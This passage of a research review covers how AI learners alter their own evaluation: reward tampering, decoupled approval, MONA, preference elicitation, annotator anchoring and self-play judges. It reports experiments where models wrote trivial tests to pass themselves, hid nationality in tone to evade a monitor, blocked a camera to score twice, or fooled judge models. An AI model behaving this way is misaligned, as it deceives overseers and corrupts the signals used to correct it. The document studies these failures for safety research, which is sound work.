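The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Developers can use its predictions as a reward. Its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, yet it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. So the incentive is present in users' ratings, and a reward model designed to avoid it doesn't reliably remove it. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the ratings or the preference model, so the study can't show that a model would pursue the incentive.

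Many of the concerning conversations involved catering, such as confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them. Some went further, with a few users adopting and acting on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had validated, and others sending messages it had written and later regretting it. But Sharma and colleagues could not compare these users with similar people who had not used the chatbot, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The evidence from real products is therefore good for catering but much weaker for changes in users' views. So far, only the simulations show a model learning to change a rater's mind because training rewarded it.

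### Rating an action the learner did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove the reward for tampering with ratings. The learner picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to adjust the probability of the rated action.

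Suppose an assistant can either sort its user's email, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating the system records. If the assistant is rated on the action it takes, sorting gets 1 and pressing gets 10, so it learns to press. Now suppose it takes each action half the time and asks for a rating of a separately chosen action. The button then adds an average of 5 to either action's rating. Sorting gets an average of 6 and pressing gets 5, so the assistant learns to sort.

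In general, let *k* be the action the learner asks about, *δ*(*k*) its deserved rating, *c* the distortion, and *g*(*k*) the change to the model that makes *k* more likely. The average training step is proportional to

E[(*δ*(*k*) + *c*) *g*(*k*)] = E[*δ*(*k*) *g*(*k*)] + E[*c*] E[*g*(*k*)].

The last factor is zero, because making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. So the distortion cancels out on average.

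The supervisor's rating has to cover an action's long-term consequences, and the learner maximises only that rating. This short-sightedness is useful because the learner gains nothing by trying to reach a place where it could tamper later.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional room where a learner collected apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor represented the latest rating, so the learner could change it by pushing a block. They counted an episode as involving tampering if the recorded and true ratings ever differed by more than 10.

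| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-sighted approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Short-sighted approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
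| True reward, unaffected by the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The learner in the last row had no reason to tamper, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly the rate of accidental collisions. Decoupled approval matched that rate when the learner used policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 18%, and decoupling removed most of the rest.

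The penalty failed because the learner spun between the two blocks and moved each one slightly, which the detector often missed. The detector had worked well on an earlier learner that hadn't trained against it.

The cancellation works only if the distortion affects every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues recognise that this is often unrealistic, since some actions mainly raise the ratings people give when asked about those same actions. Flattery is probably an example, because a person has to read a flattering reply to rate it, even if the chatbot sends a different one. Decoupling would help if flattery put the user in a good mood and raised all later ratings, but not if the user simply preferred the flattering reply.

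Decoupled feedback is also hard to provide because the supervisor must judge what an action would have led to without seeing it happen. In the experiments, the ratings came from a program that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. Human supervisors would be less accurate and far more expensive.

### Judging a plan before seeing its results

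A later method combines short-sighted training with longer-sighted approval in tasks that take several steps. *MONA* is named after it, and the letters stand for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For an action *a* in situation *s*, the learner maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Standard reinforcement learning also passes later rewards back to earlier actions, which teaches the learner to set up situations where high scores are easy. MONA leaves out that step, so a plan can affect training only if its individual actions look useful to the overseer.

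In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. Under standard training, the first model learned to make its own evaluation easier by writing correct but trivial tests, many with the same expected answer, and then code that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on a hidden set of thorough tests.

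In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each one using only the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under standard training, the model learned to hide nationality in its choice of words. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, and an English applicant's identical finances in a more doubtful tone. This misled the monitor without changing how the monitor worked. With MONA, changing the stated nationality made little difference to the model's performance, so its decisions apparently did not depend on nationality.

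The third experiment was a small grid in which a learner was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so a learner that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original data that standard training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases. With MONA, the learner never used the trick and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

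MONA depends on overseers who judge an action before they see its results. When the researchers instead based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals came back. The copy responded to the tone of the rewritten applications, so a biased tone led to better decisions and earned more approval. Exploration relies on real outcomes to correct mistaken expectations, so it conflicts with keeping those outcomes out of the approval.

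A MONA learner will also miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* gives the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. In early 2025 the MONA researchers considered this drawback too serious for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

Replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one may cause further problems. Heath trained classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to the camera trick, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The best version never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure may reflect too little training. The low success rate also makes the absence of cheating less impressive, since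 a learner that rarely manages to do anything is unlikely to manage the trick.

MONA does not prevent tricks that earn reward in a single step, such as a flattering reply that gets an immediate thumbs-up. It therefore would not have prevented the sycophancy at OpenAI or the cheerful goodbyes at Meta. It could help with the persuasion in the simulated advice conversations, where the chatbot changed the user's decision first and was rewarded later, as long as the overseer did not approve of the persuasion itself.

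Selection after training could also restore the longer-term incentive. Krueger and colleagues' learners each considered only the current round, but an outer loop that copied the most successful ones was enough to make them invest in future rounds. If a company trained several chatbots with MONA and released the one with the highest ratings after a month, it could still choose one that had made its users easier to please.

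## Can people be asked for their preferences without changing them?

A chatbot trained on ratings learns from whatever feedback its users give, but other systems choose which questions to ask. They show someone two options, record which one the person prefers, and use many such answers to infer what the person wants. Asking is exploration if the question only reveals a preference the person already had. But if the question helped create the preference, the system has changed the standard it will be judged by, perhaps without anyone intending it.

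### Choosing which comparison to show

Preference learning usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, each option has a hidden reward *r*, and the probability that a person prefers option A to option B is

P(A over B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the answers can show that someone likes A more than B but not whether they like either. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, estimating the weights is a logistic regression on the differences between the options' features.

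A robot carries coffee past its owner and has to learn how much the owner minds the mug coming close. Let *w* be the reward the owner attaches to each extra 10 cm of distance. The robot considers *w* = 0 and *w* = 2 equally likely. If it offers two routes whose distances from the owner differ by 10 cm, an owner with *w* = 0 picks at random, and an owner with *w* = 2 picks the farther route 88% of the time. Under the formula for expected information gain from active learning, the robot expects to gain 0.13 bits from this question. It expects 0.30 bits if the routes differ by 30 cm, because an owner with *w* = 2 would then choose the farther one 99.8% of the time. It expects to gain nothing if the routes are equally far from the owner.

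Fisher information, another common criterion, measures how precisely an answer would pin down a weight near its current estimate. For one feature it is

*I*(*w*) = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²,

where *d* is the difference between the options and *p* is the probability of choosing the first. If the robot already believes that *w* is close to 2, the 10 cm question scores 0.105 and the 30 cm question only 0.022. The owner would take the much wider route almost every time whether *w* was 1.8 or 2.2, so the answer would hardly refine the estimate. The two criteria can therefore favour opposite questions, with stark contrasts better for telling rough possibilities apart and closer calls better for refining an estimate. With several features, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and designers often choose the comparisons that make its determinant as large as possible.

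*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies the information-gain rule to robots that have already watched a person demonstrate a task. People can't attend to everything while demonstrating, so someone moving a mug may steer it carefully around a laptop but forget how close it gets to a person nearby. A robot that assumes the demonstration reflects all of the demonstrator's preferences starts with a wrong belief about how much that distance matters, and its first questions go toward correcting it. The paper's method detects which features the demonstrations neglected and starts with no assumption about them. In simulations, the learned behaviour earned 13.0% more reward than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% more after ten.

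In their user study, 12 people taught a simulated robot arm to carry coffee. The researchers told them the four aims (a level mug, a low path over the table, and a safe distance from both the laptop and the person) and showed them three good routes. Each participant tried the old and new starting beliefs, with and without an explanation, and answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. The explanation was a message with the name of the neglected feature and a request to focus on it.

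Changing the starting beliefs (*F* = 126.7) and adding explanations (*F* = 71.9) each significantly improved the robot's preferred routes, as scored by the true weights. In a study of this size, an *F* above about 4.8 is significant. Each change also made the other more effective (*F* = 15.3). With an explanation, participants found the questions easier, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. But they did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they showed no significant preference for any version. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

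### Does an explanation inform the answer or push it?

Suppose an owner gives distance a weight of 1 and a level mug a weight of 3. Route A keeps the mug two units farther away than route B but tilts it one unit more. When the owner weighs both, A scores 2 − 3 = −1 relative to B, and the owner picks it only 27% of the time. After being told to focus on distance, the owner compares only distance and picks A 88% of the time.

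The message has reversed the likely answer. Whether that misleads the robot depends on how it interprets the answer. Merker and colleagues' robot assumes that the owner ignored everything except the named feature, so it correctly learns that this owner likes distance. A robot that assumed the owner had weighed everything would wrongly conclude that distance matters more to them than a level mug. The message also favours neither answer about distance, since someone who liked having coffee within reach would choose the closer route. A message such as "most people choose A" would push everyone toward A whatever they wanted, which makes the answer less informative.

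Focusing people on one feature has a drawback even when the robot interprets their answers correctly. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations improved performance at first, but it later declined. The answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

The user study can't show whether explanations change what people want, because the researchers gave the participants their aims. The experiment measured how well the robot recovered those aims.

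### Can choosing create a preference?

Outside such experiments, people may have no settled preference to recover. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research from psychology and economics and conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". People favour a medical treatment more when they read about survival rates than about death rates, though the probabilities are identical. Their stated preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. After making a choice, people often come to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, especially when their initial preference was weak.

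An efficient learner tends to ask about weak preferences, because for a difference of a given size, *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half. So to learn how an owner trades distance against tilt, the robot looks for pairs of routes that differ a lot in both but are hard to choose between. If choosing one makes the owner fonder of that kind of route, later answers will agree with the first, and the robot will record a consistent preference that its own question helped to form.

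Different methods of asking can also yield different preferences. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as a prompt in which they described those preferences. Participants often chose the less accurate of the two methods. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in chatbot replies with how they rated 29,347 replies. Their priorities among seven listed qualities did not predict how much higher they rated longer replies, but their written requests for shorter or longer answers did.

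These results suggest that choices and specific requests predict behaviour better, but that doesn't settle which preference should be the standard. Someone who says that accuracy matters most and then rewards long replies might, on reflection, stand by what they said rather than what they did.

### Choosing whom to ask

Companies that train language models collect comparisons from many annotators, people who label or compare data, and usually treat their answers as if one person had given them. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that in three well-known projects, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. They let the learner choose which "teacher" to ask. A teacher with rationality *β* prefers option *i* to option *j* with probability

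σ(*β*(*U*(*i*) − *U*(*j*))),

where *U* is a reward function that all the teachers share. A *β* of zero means random answers, and a high *β* means almost no mistakes.

A less accurate teacher can be more useful than a more accurate one. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends conferences to a student and asks professors which kinds of paper are relevant. Papers on applications are worth 8 and papers on benchmarks 5. The best conference for the student has mostly application papers, but if those were worth only 6, another conference would be better. A nearly perfect professor prefers applications in either case, so the system can't tell from the answers whether they are worth 8 or 6. A noisier professor, with *β* = 0.5, prefers applications 82% of the time if they are worth 8 and 62% if they are worth 6, so the system can estimate the gap from repeated answers. This works only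 with a moderate amount of noise. For the noisy professor in the paper's example, whose *β* is 0.01, the figures would be 50.7% and 50.2%, and telling them apart would take tens of thousands of answers.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of this task 25 times each. A learner that chose its professor earned more than one that got a professor at random, and the random one typically failed to identify the best conference. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) had studied a similar choice with each teacher's error rate known in advance. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) used simulated trainers to test a method that estimates the trainers' reliability during training and asks about the actions the learner is least sure of.

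All these methods assume that a right answer exists and that teachers differ only in how often they give it. Choosing a teacher is then like the child's choice between parents who always agree. It may affect how reliable the answer is, but it doesn't change which answer is right.

If annotators want different things, a method that assumes there is one right answer can misread disagreement as error. Erskine and colleagues build on a rule that multiplies the weight of an action by *C*/(1 − *C*) each time a trainer approves it, where *C* is the trainer's estimated probability of being right. With *C* at 0.8, approval multiplies the weight by 4. Suppose four people train a driving program, and three of them like speed while the fourth likes a gentle ride. The fourth disagrees with the others so often that the program might estimate that person's *C* at 0.2. Their approval then divides an action's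 weight by 4, so the program becomes less likely to take the actions they approve.

When people's values differ, a learner that chooses whom to ask can also be choosing the standard it is judged by. For example, a child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor" can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask. Freedman and colleagues leave out the case of differing values, and describe how to combine such values as an open problem in social choice theory.

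Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, address it directly. A language model guesses each person's preferences, and the system can replace only some of the guesses with the person's real answers. The value of one more question is roughly proportional to

*s* × *w* × (*U* + 0.5)^(*ρ* − 1),

where *s* is the error the answer is expected to remove, *w* is the priority that the designers give that person, and *U* measures how accurately the training data already represent them. In one of their main settings, *ρ* is −5 and members of a priority group have double weight. A question to someone with a *U* of 0.7 then counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally useful one to someone with a *U* of 0.9. It would even take precedence over a question to a well-represented member of the priority group, which counts only twice as much.

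In experiments with synthetic people, using real answers for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on guesses and training only on real answers. Because the trained model receives each person's profile, better data about one person need not override another's wishes. The designers also set the priorities openly, and the system gains nothing by favouring people who are easy to please, unlike a system that chose its annotators to raise its own ratings.

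### When people see the model's answer first

Many companies use a language model to label text and ask people to check the labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a model's labels affects the labels people choose. They had 410 annotators mark which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations, including 200 excerpts about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others first saw labels from the language models GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The table gives the results for GPT-4 on the New York excerpts.

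| Share of the model's labels that people also chose | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five agree | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four agree | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five agree | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions did not save time, but they made people more confident in their answers. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19, which would change a health department's view of why people got vaccinated.

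The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels. Its average F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison, though neither model had changed. As with the lender's review team in the first example, this is evaluator shaping without intent. Scoring the models against the unassisted labels removes the gain.

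Some of the shift may have been improvement, because suggestions can draw attention to things people miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, reports that when people labelled large batches without help, their labels were usually right but often covered only about half of the cases they should have. The model found some of the missing ones. The New York task had no reference for judging which labels were better. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with the unassisted annotators, so part of the shift was probably towards a reading that the models shared but people didn't.

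*WhoSaidIt* avoids the problem by showing annotators the model's labels only after they have made their own first judgement. The annotators can then correct oversights, and the researchers keep a record of what the annotators thought beforehand.

Conversation can change people's moral judgements as well as the labels they give. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, compared with a control group, and the shift was still present after 14 days. Asking for a first judgement before showing a suggestion protects that judgement, but this is harder to do with someone who talks to an assistant every day, because by the second month any "first" judgement may already reflect earlier conversations.

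### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues, whose example of the reluctant poet appeared earlier, treat such changes as part of the problem rather than as measurement errors. In their model, a person's cognitive state *θ* includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the world and *θ*, and each *θ* has its own reward function for judging what happens.

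In their main example, an assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first dislikes such material and scores it at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the assistant then does nothing, he returns to his original state. Let doing nothing score zero for the original Bob. If the assistant shows conspiracy theories at every step and each step counts as Bob feels at the time, the total after *T* steps is

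−100 + 100(*T* − 1) = 100(*T* − 2).

The total reward from converting Bob is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best to convert him. Over ten steps, the system earns 800. The original Bob would score those ten steps at −1,000, and the converted Bob at +1,000.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy by his original preferences is never to show him conspiracy theories, and the best policy by his later ones is always to show them.

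Most people would say the original Bob is right, but the numbers alone don't justify that, because they could also describe a man who hates his first session at the gym and then comes to love exercise. Carroll and colleagues note that, more generally, a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. The judgement that Bob has been manipulated therefore depends on facts the model leaves out, such as whether what he learned was true.

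They compare eight ways to define what an aligned system should maximise.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step, since his first objection no longer counts |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences, and can still change the person, as with the poet |
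| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up improvements that the system could bring, and can still push the poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, which must develop as they would have without the system | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
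| Privileged reward | One set that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | Often permits nothing but inaction |

The last objective allows a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Doing nothing always meets the first condition, but Kanwal and Tran are wrong to object that it always qualifies, because it fails the second whenever the assistant could help one version of Bob without harming another. In this example the assistant can't do that, so it must do nothing. With the same numbers, it would also have to leave the other man at home instead of encouraging him to try the gym.

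### Is there a standard to leave alone?

The working hypothesis assumes there is a standard to alter. For a loan or a car crash, people can set the standard before the learner starts. When the standard is what a person wants, this may be impossible, because wants can change with or without the learner, and asking about them helps form them. An instruction to leave the standard alone is then ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which version.

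Following the earliest version of a person's preferences can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that always follows the earlier instruction overrides what an adult now says she wants. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns its reward from Charlie when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them past the point when he might have come to question them. Updating the reward periodically may not help, because if the chatbot has kept Charlie thinking the same way, he will express the same preference again.

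Societies change their values too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that alignment methods that adopt one fixed set of values fail to account for this, and that personal assistants that treat a user's current preferences as the target make a similar mistake.

A system that follows every change in a person's answers will also make mistakes, because some changes are only noise. Suppose someone answers a moral question differently in March and in June. They may have thought hard about it in between, or they may have read the question carelessly the second time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should learn from the first kind of change and may need to ignore the second. But the system can't tell them apart from the two answers alone, because it needs to know why the answer changed.

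This objection doesn't affect the clearest cases in lending, where a borrower either repays the loan or doesn't, but it does apply to assistants, news feeds and chatbots, whose users supply the standard. For those systems, the hypothesis needs something to compare the user with, and people have proposed at least three candidates.

### Consent, reflection and an uninfluenced baseline

Under the first proposal, influence is acceptable if the person agreed to it. *AI and My Values* (2026) found that 85% of participants were concerned about companies building profiles of their values, and argues that privacy policies are not enough. A system that infers people's values should do so visibly and within limits, and people should be able to withdraw their permission. These conditions would expose hidden influence, but consent works less well when people's preferences change. Alice consented to the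 refusals that she now wants to cancel. The right to withdraw protects people only while they can still see something to object to, and once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he won't want to withdraw.

A second proposal is to check whether the person endorses the change on reflection. Kanwal and Tran would allow a policy only if the person, looking back from the end, is not too dissatisfied with what happened. Taken alone, this has the same flaw as the final-reward objective, since Bob, once converted, is delighted. Sharma and colleagues used stricter criteria to classify conversations with Claude. They did not count a change of view as distortion if the user had reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that the result represented their own values. Nor did they count changes in values that followed from the AI correcting a factual mistake. These criteria cover how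 the change came about as well as how the person feels about it, but Bob might still sincerely report that he had thought everything through.

Another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions gives a firmer reason to reject Bob's conversion. It rules out systems that are expected to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs shape what they want. Persuading Bob of false conspiracy theories violates this condition, whether we ask him before or after he is converted. An assistant that gets someone to try the gym need not violate it. But the condition doesn't cover changes that involve no false belief, such as when a news feed makes its readers care more about celebrities.

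The third proposal compares the person with how they would have developed under some baseline policy *π*₀, and limits the difference. Kanwal and Tran write the limit as

Σ *d*(E[*θ*ₜ under *π*], E[*θ*ₜ under *π*₀]) ≤ *B*, summed over all times *t*,

where *π* is the system's policy, *d* is a measure of distance and *B* is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to each step, so that the system can't use up the whole allowance at once. The baseline need not be the absence of any influence. For a teaching program, it could be what a pupil would have come to value with a human tutor.

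As written, the formula misses some influence because it averages the person's possible states before comparing them. For example, a system could toss a coin to decide whether to push a political moderate to the far left or the far right. If the moderate would otherwise have stayed at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, the average is 0 under both policies, so the measured influence is zero. The test for unriggable learning has the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would catch this case because it compares the probabilities of every path the person's preferences could take.

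Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that staying close to the baseline is the wrong goal when someone's existing path includes addiction or violence. They describe how to choose the baseline and how large *B* should be as open questions that involve value judgements.

A baseline is most useful when someone can observe it. The annotators who worked without suggestions provided one, and comparing their labels with the other annotators' showed how far GPT-4 had moved the labels. A company could similarly turn off an assistant's personalised suggestions for a random tenth of users and compare their views with everyone else's after a year. Someone would still have to judge whether any difference was harmful, since some changes are intended, as when parents hire a tutor for their child.

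## On which side of the line are language models that make their own training data?

Asking people for their preferences is slow and expensive, so some researchers train language models on tasks that the models write themselves. In this training, called self-play, a proposer invents a task and a solver, often a copy of the same model, attempts it. Whether the model is finding something out or changing its own standard depends largely on what marks the answers.

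| What marks the answers | What enters from outside | What the model can alter | What would be evaluator shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside program | The result of running or checking each task | Tasks and answers | Tampering with the program |
| A fixed judge model | The judge's opinions, including its mistakes | Answers, and sometimes tasks | Changing the judge or its scoring criteria |
| The model itself, or a judge trained on its answers | Mostly what the judge knew at the start | Tasks, answers and later versions of the judge | Any rise in score that comes from changes in the judge and not from better answers |

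### Python as the examiner

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Python as the outside checker. The model proposes a short program and an input. Python runs the program to get the correct output, which the model must then predict without running the code. In other tasks, the model gets the output and must find an input that produces it, or sees examples of inputs and outputs and must write the program.

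Training used no tasks written by people except one starting example, a program that returns its input. A seven-billion-parameter coding model still improved its average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests. People wrote those tests, so the measured gains don't depend on the model's choice of questions.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from running a program, because the program and its input already determine the output. A real model often can't work out the output, so it learns from running the program in Python, much as a lender learns from seeing a loan repaid.

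The model chooses the programs, but running them determines what they print. Zhao and colleagues reject programs that use certain packages able to harm the system running them. A program that rewrote the checker would clearly be shaping the evaluator. They also run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ, since a program that prints a random number has no right answer. This check takes little compute but can miss random programs, because one that prints "heads" or "tails" at random will pass half the time.

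Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much this filter matters. They trained a small model to predict the output of Python programs and of expressions in an artificial language where every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. Some solvers earned reward when Python confirmed their answers. Others answered each question 16 times and earned reward according to how many of the 16 answers matched.

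| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct answer | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct answer | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, solvers that trained for agreement repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. On Python, the gap between their agreement score and their true accuracy reached about 1.0, the largest possible, within roughly 200 training steps. Solvers that trained on Python's answers failed because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on accidents such as the order in which Python stores a set, so there was no stable answer to learn. In the artificial language, which doesn't allow such programs, these solvers stayed close to their starting performance.

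Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters more than the reward. But their filter runs every program, so even the solvers trained for agreement got some outside help. Although they were never given the right output, they trained only on questions that had one. Their rise from 14% to 67% suggests that the model could already produce many of the right answers and that training made it do so more consistently.

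In a further experiment, they admitted some of the faulty programs. When they admitted 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test questions fell only slightly, from 67.4% to 66.8%. When they admitted 40%, accuracy on those questions was 0.4%. An average over several kinds of test hid this collapse, because it was still slightly above its starting level.

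### Rewards for difficult questions

A proposer needs a reward of its own, or it might write the same easy question forever. Zhao and colleagues give it nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise

1 − (the solver's success rate).

They describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never gets right. If the solver makes eight attempts, the reward is 0.5 for a task it solves four times and 0.875 for a task it solves once.

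Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that does peak in the middle. Their system has no outside checker. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for repeating itself. The reward is highest when five answers in ten agree.

This is close to uncertainty sampling in active learning, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the proposer writes, "A bus leaves at 8 and arrives at 5. How long is the trip?" The answer is 9 hours or 21 hours, depending on what the question means. If the solver splits evenly between them, the proposer earns the full reward for a question with no right answer. Huang and colleagues keep only questions on which three to seven answers agree. This filter removes many unclear questions, but it would keep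 the one about the bus. Dropping the filter lowered the average score on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7.

The solver's labels were checked against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were treated as correct, on 200 questions from each round. The labels were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The solver's average on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 over those rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. The questions had become harder, as intended, but the solver labelled them less reliably. A smaller model's average peaked after one round.

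A badly chosen reward can lead the proposer to generate unhelpful problems even when the checker is perfect. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They argue that proposers in long training runs drift towards artificially complicated problems, which earn the difficulty reward but don't help the solver improve. To counter this, they have the same model also act as a guide that scores each problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems the solver hasn't yet solved. In fewer than 80 rounds, this system passed the level at which they projected their best ordinary reinforcement learner would stall. After 200 rounds, the system's 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each.

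The guide is a model judging its own work, but it only affects which problems the solver practises on. Lean still checks whether each proof is valid, so a biased guide can waste training time without causing invalid proofs to be accepted.

*CompassPlay* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a task would teach. It calculates how the solver would change after training on a proposed task, and compares this with the change from training on a fixed set of outside problems with known solutions. The more closely the two changes point in the same direction, the larger the proposer's reward. A confusing question should get little reward under this rule, because learning its answer is unlikely to help with the outside problems. However, someone has to supply those problems, and the quality of the proposed tasks depends on how well the problems were chosen.

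Rules about a task's form are a weaker safeguard. The filter in *Explorer-Zero* (2026) requires each proposal to include a description and a checklist without repeated items, and to mention only applications and objects that the proposer encountered. The share of proposals that passed rose from about 45% to about 80% during training. This shows that the proposer learned to satisfy the rules, but not that its tasks got better.

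### Convincing a judge that never changes

No program can check whether an essay is well argued or advice is sensible. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that even the difficulty of such tasks is hard to define, because there is no success rate to measure. Developers often use another language model as the judge instead and keep it fixed during training.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) scored models with both the judge that trained them and a larger judge not used in training. By the end, the training judges gave nearly every model close to the maximum score. The larger judge's scores showed severe reward hacking in models trained by judges that didn't reason before giving a verdict, meaning that these models had learned to score well without answering well. Models trained by judges that reasoned first also improved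 on the larger judge's scores, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

A model that earns high marks for bad answers in this way has not changed the judge or the criteria, so it is not shaping the evaluator by the definitions used so far. The informal check from the lending example also fails here, because scoring the answers again with the old judge would give the same high marks. Someone can expose the problem only by applying a standard that was not used in training.

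A second judge may share the first one's mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models against their own verdicts on school mathematics problems and compared those verdicts with an answer key that the judge never saw. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at 20%. The gap between the two reached 74 points, and the most it could have been at that accuracy was 80. Judges from other model families made many of the same mistakes, and a strict panel from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. So the rising scores from the larger judge in the previous experiment are encouraging but can't show that the answers improved.

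Zhou's models had to answer with their reasoning suppressed, which helps explain their low accuracy and made a large gap possible. The same pattern also appeared without training, when Zhou picked the highest-scoring of several answers to programming and competition mathematics problems.

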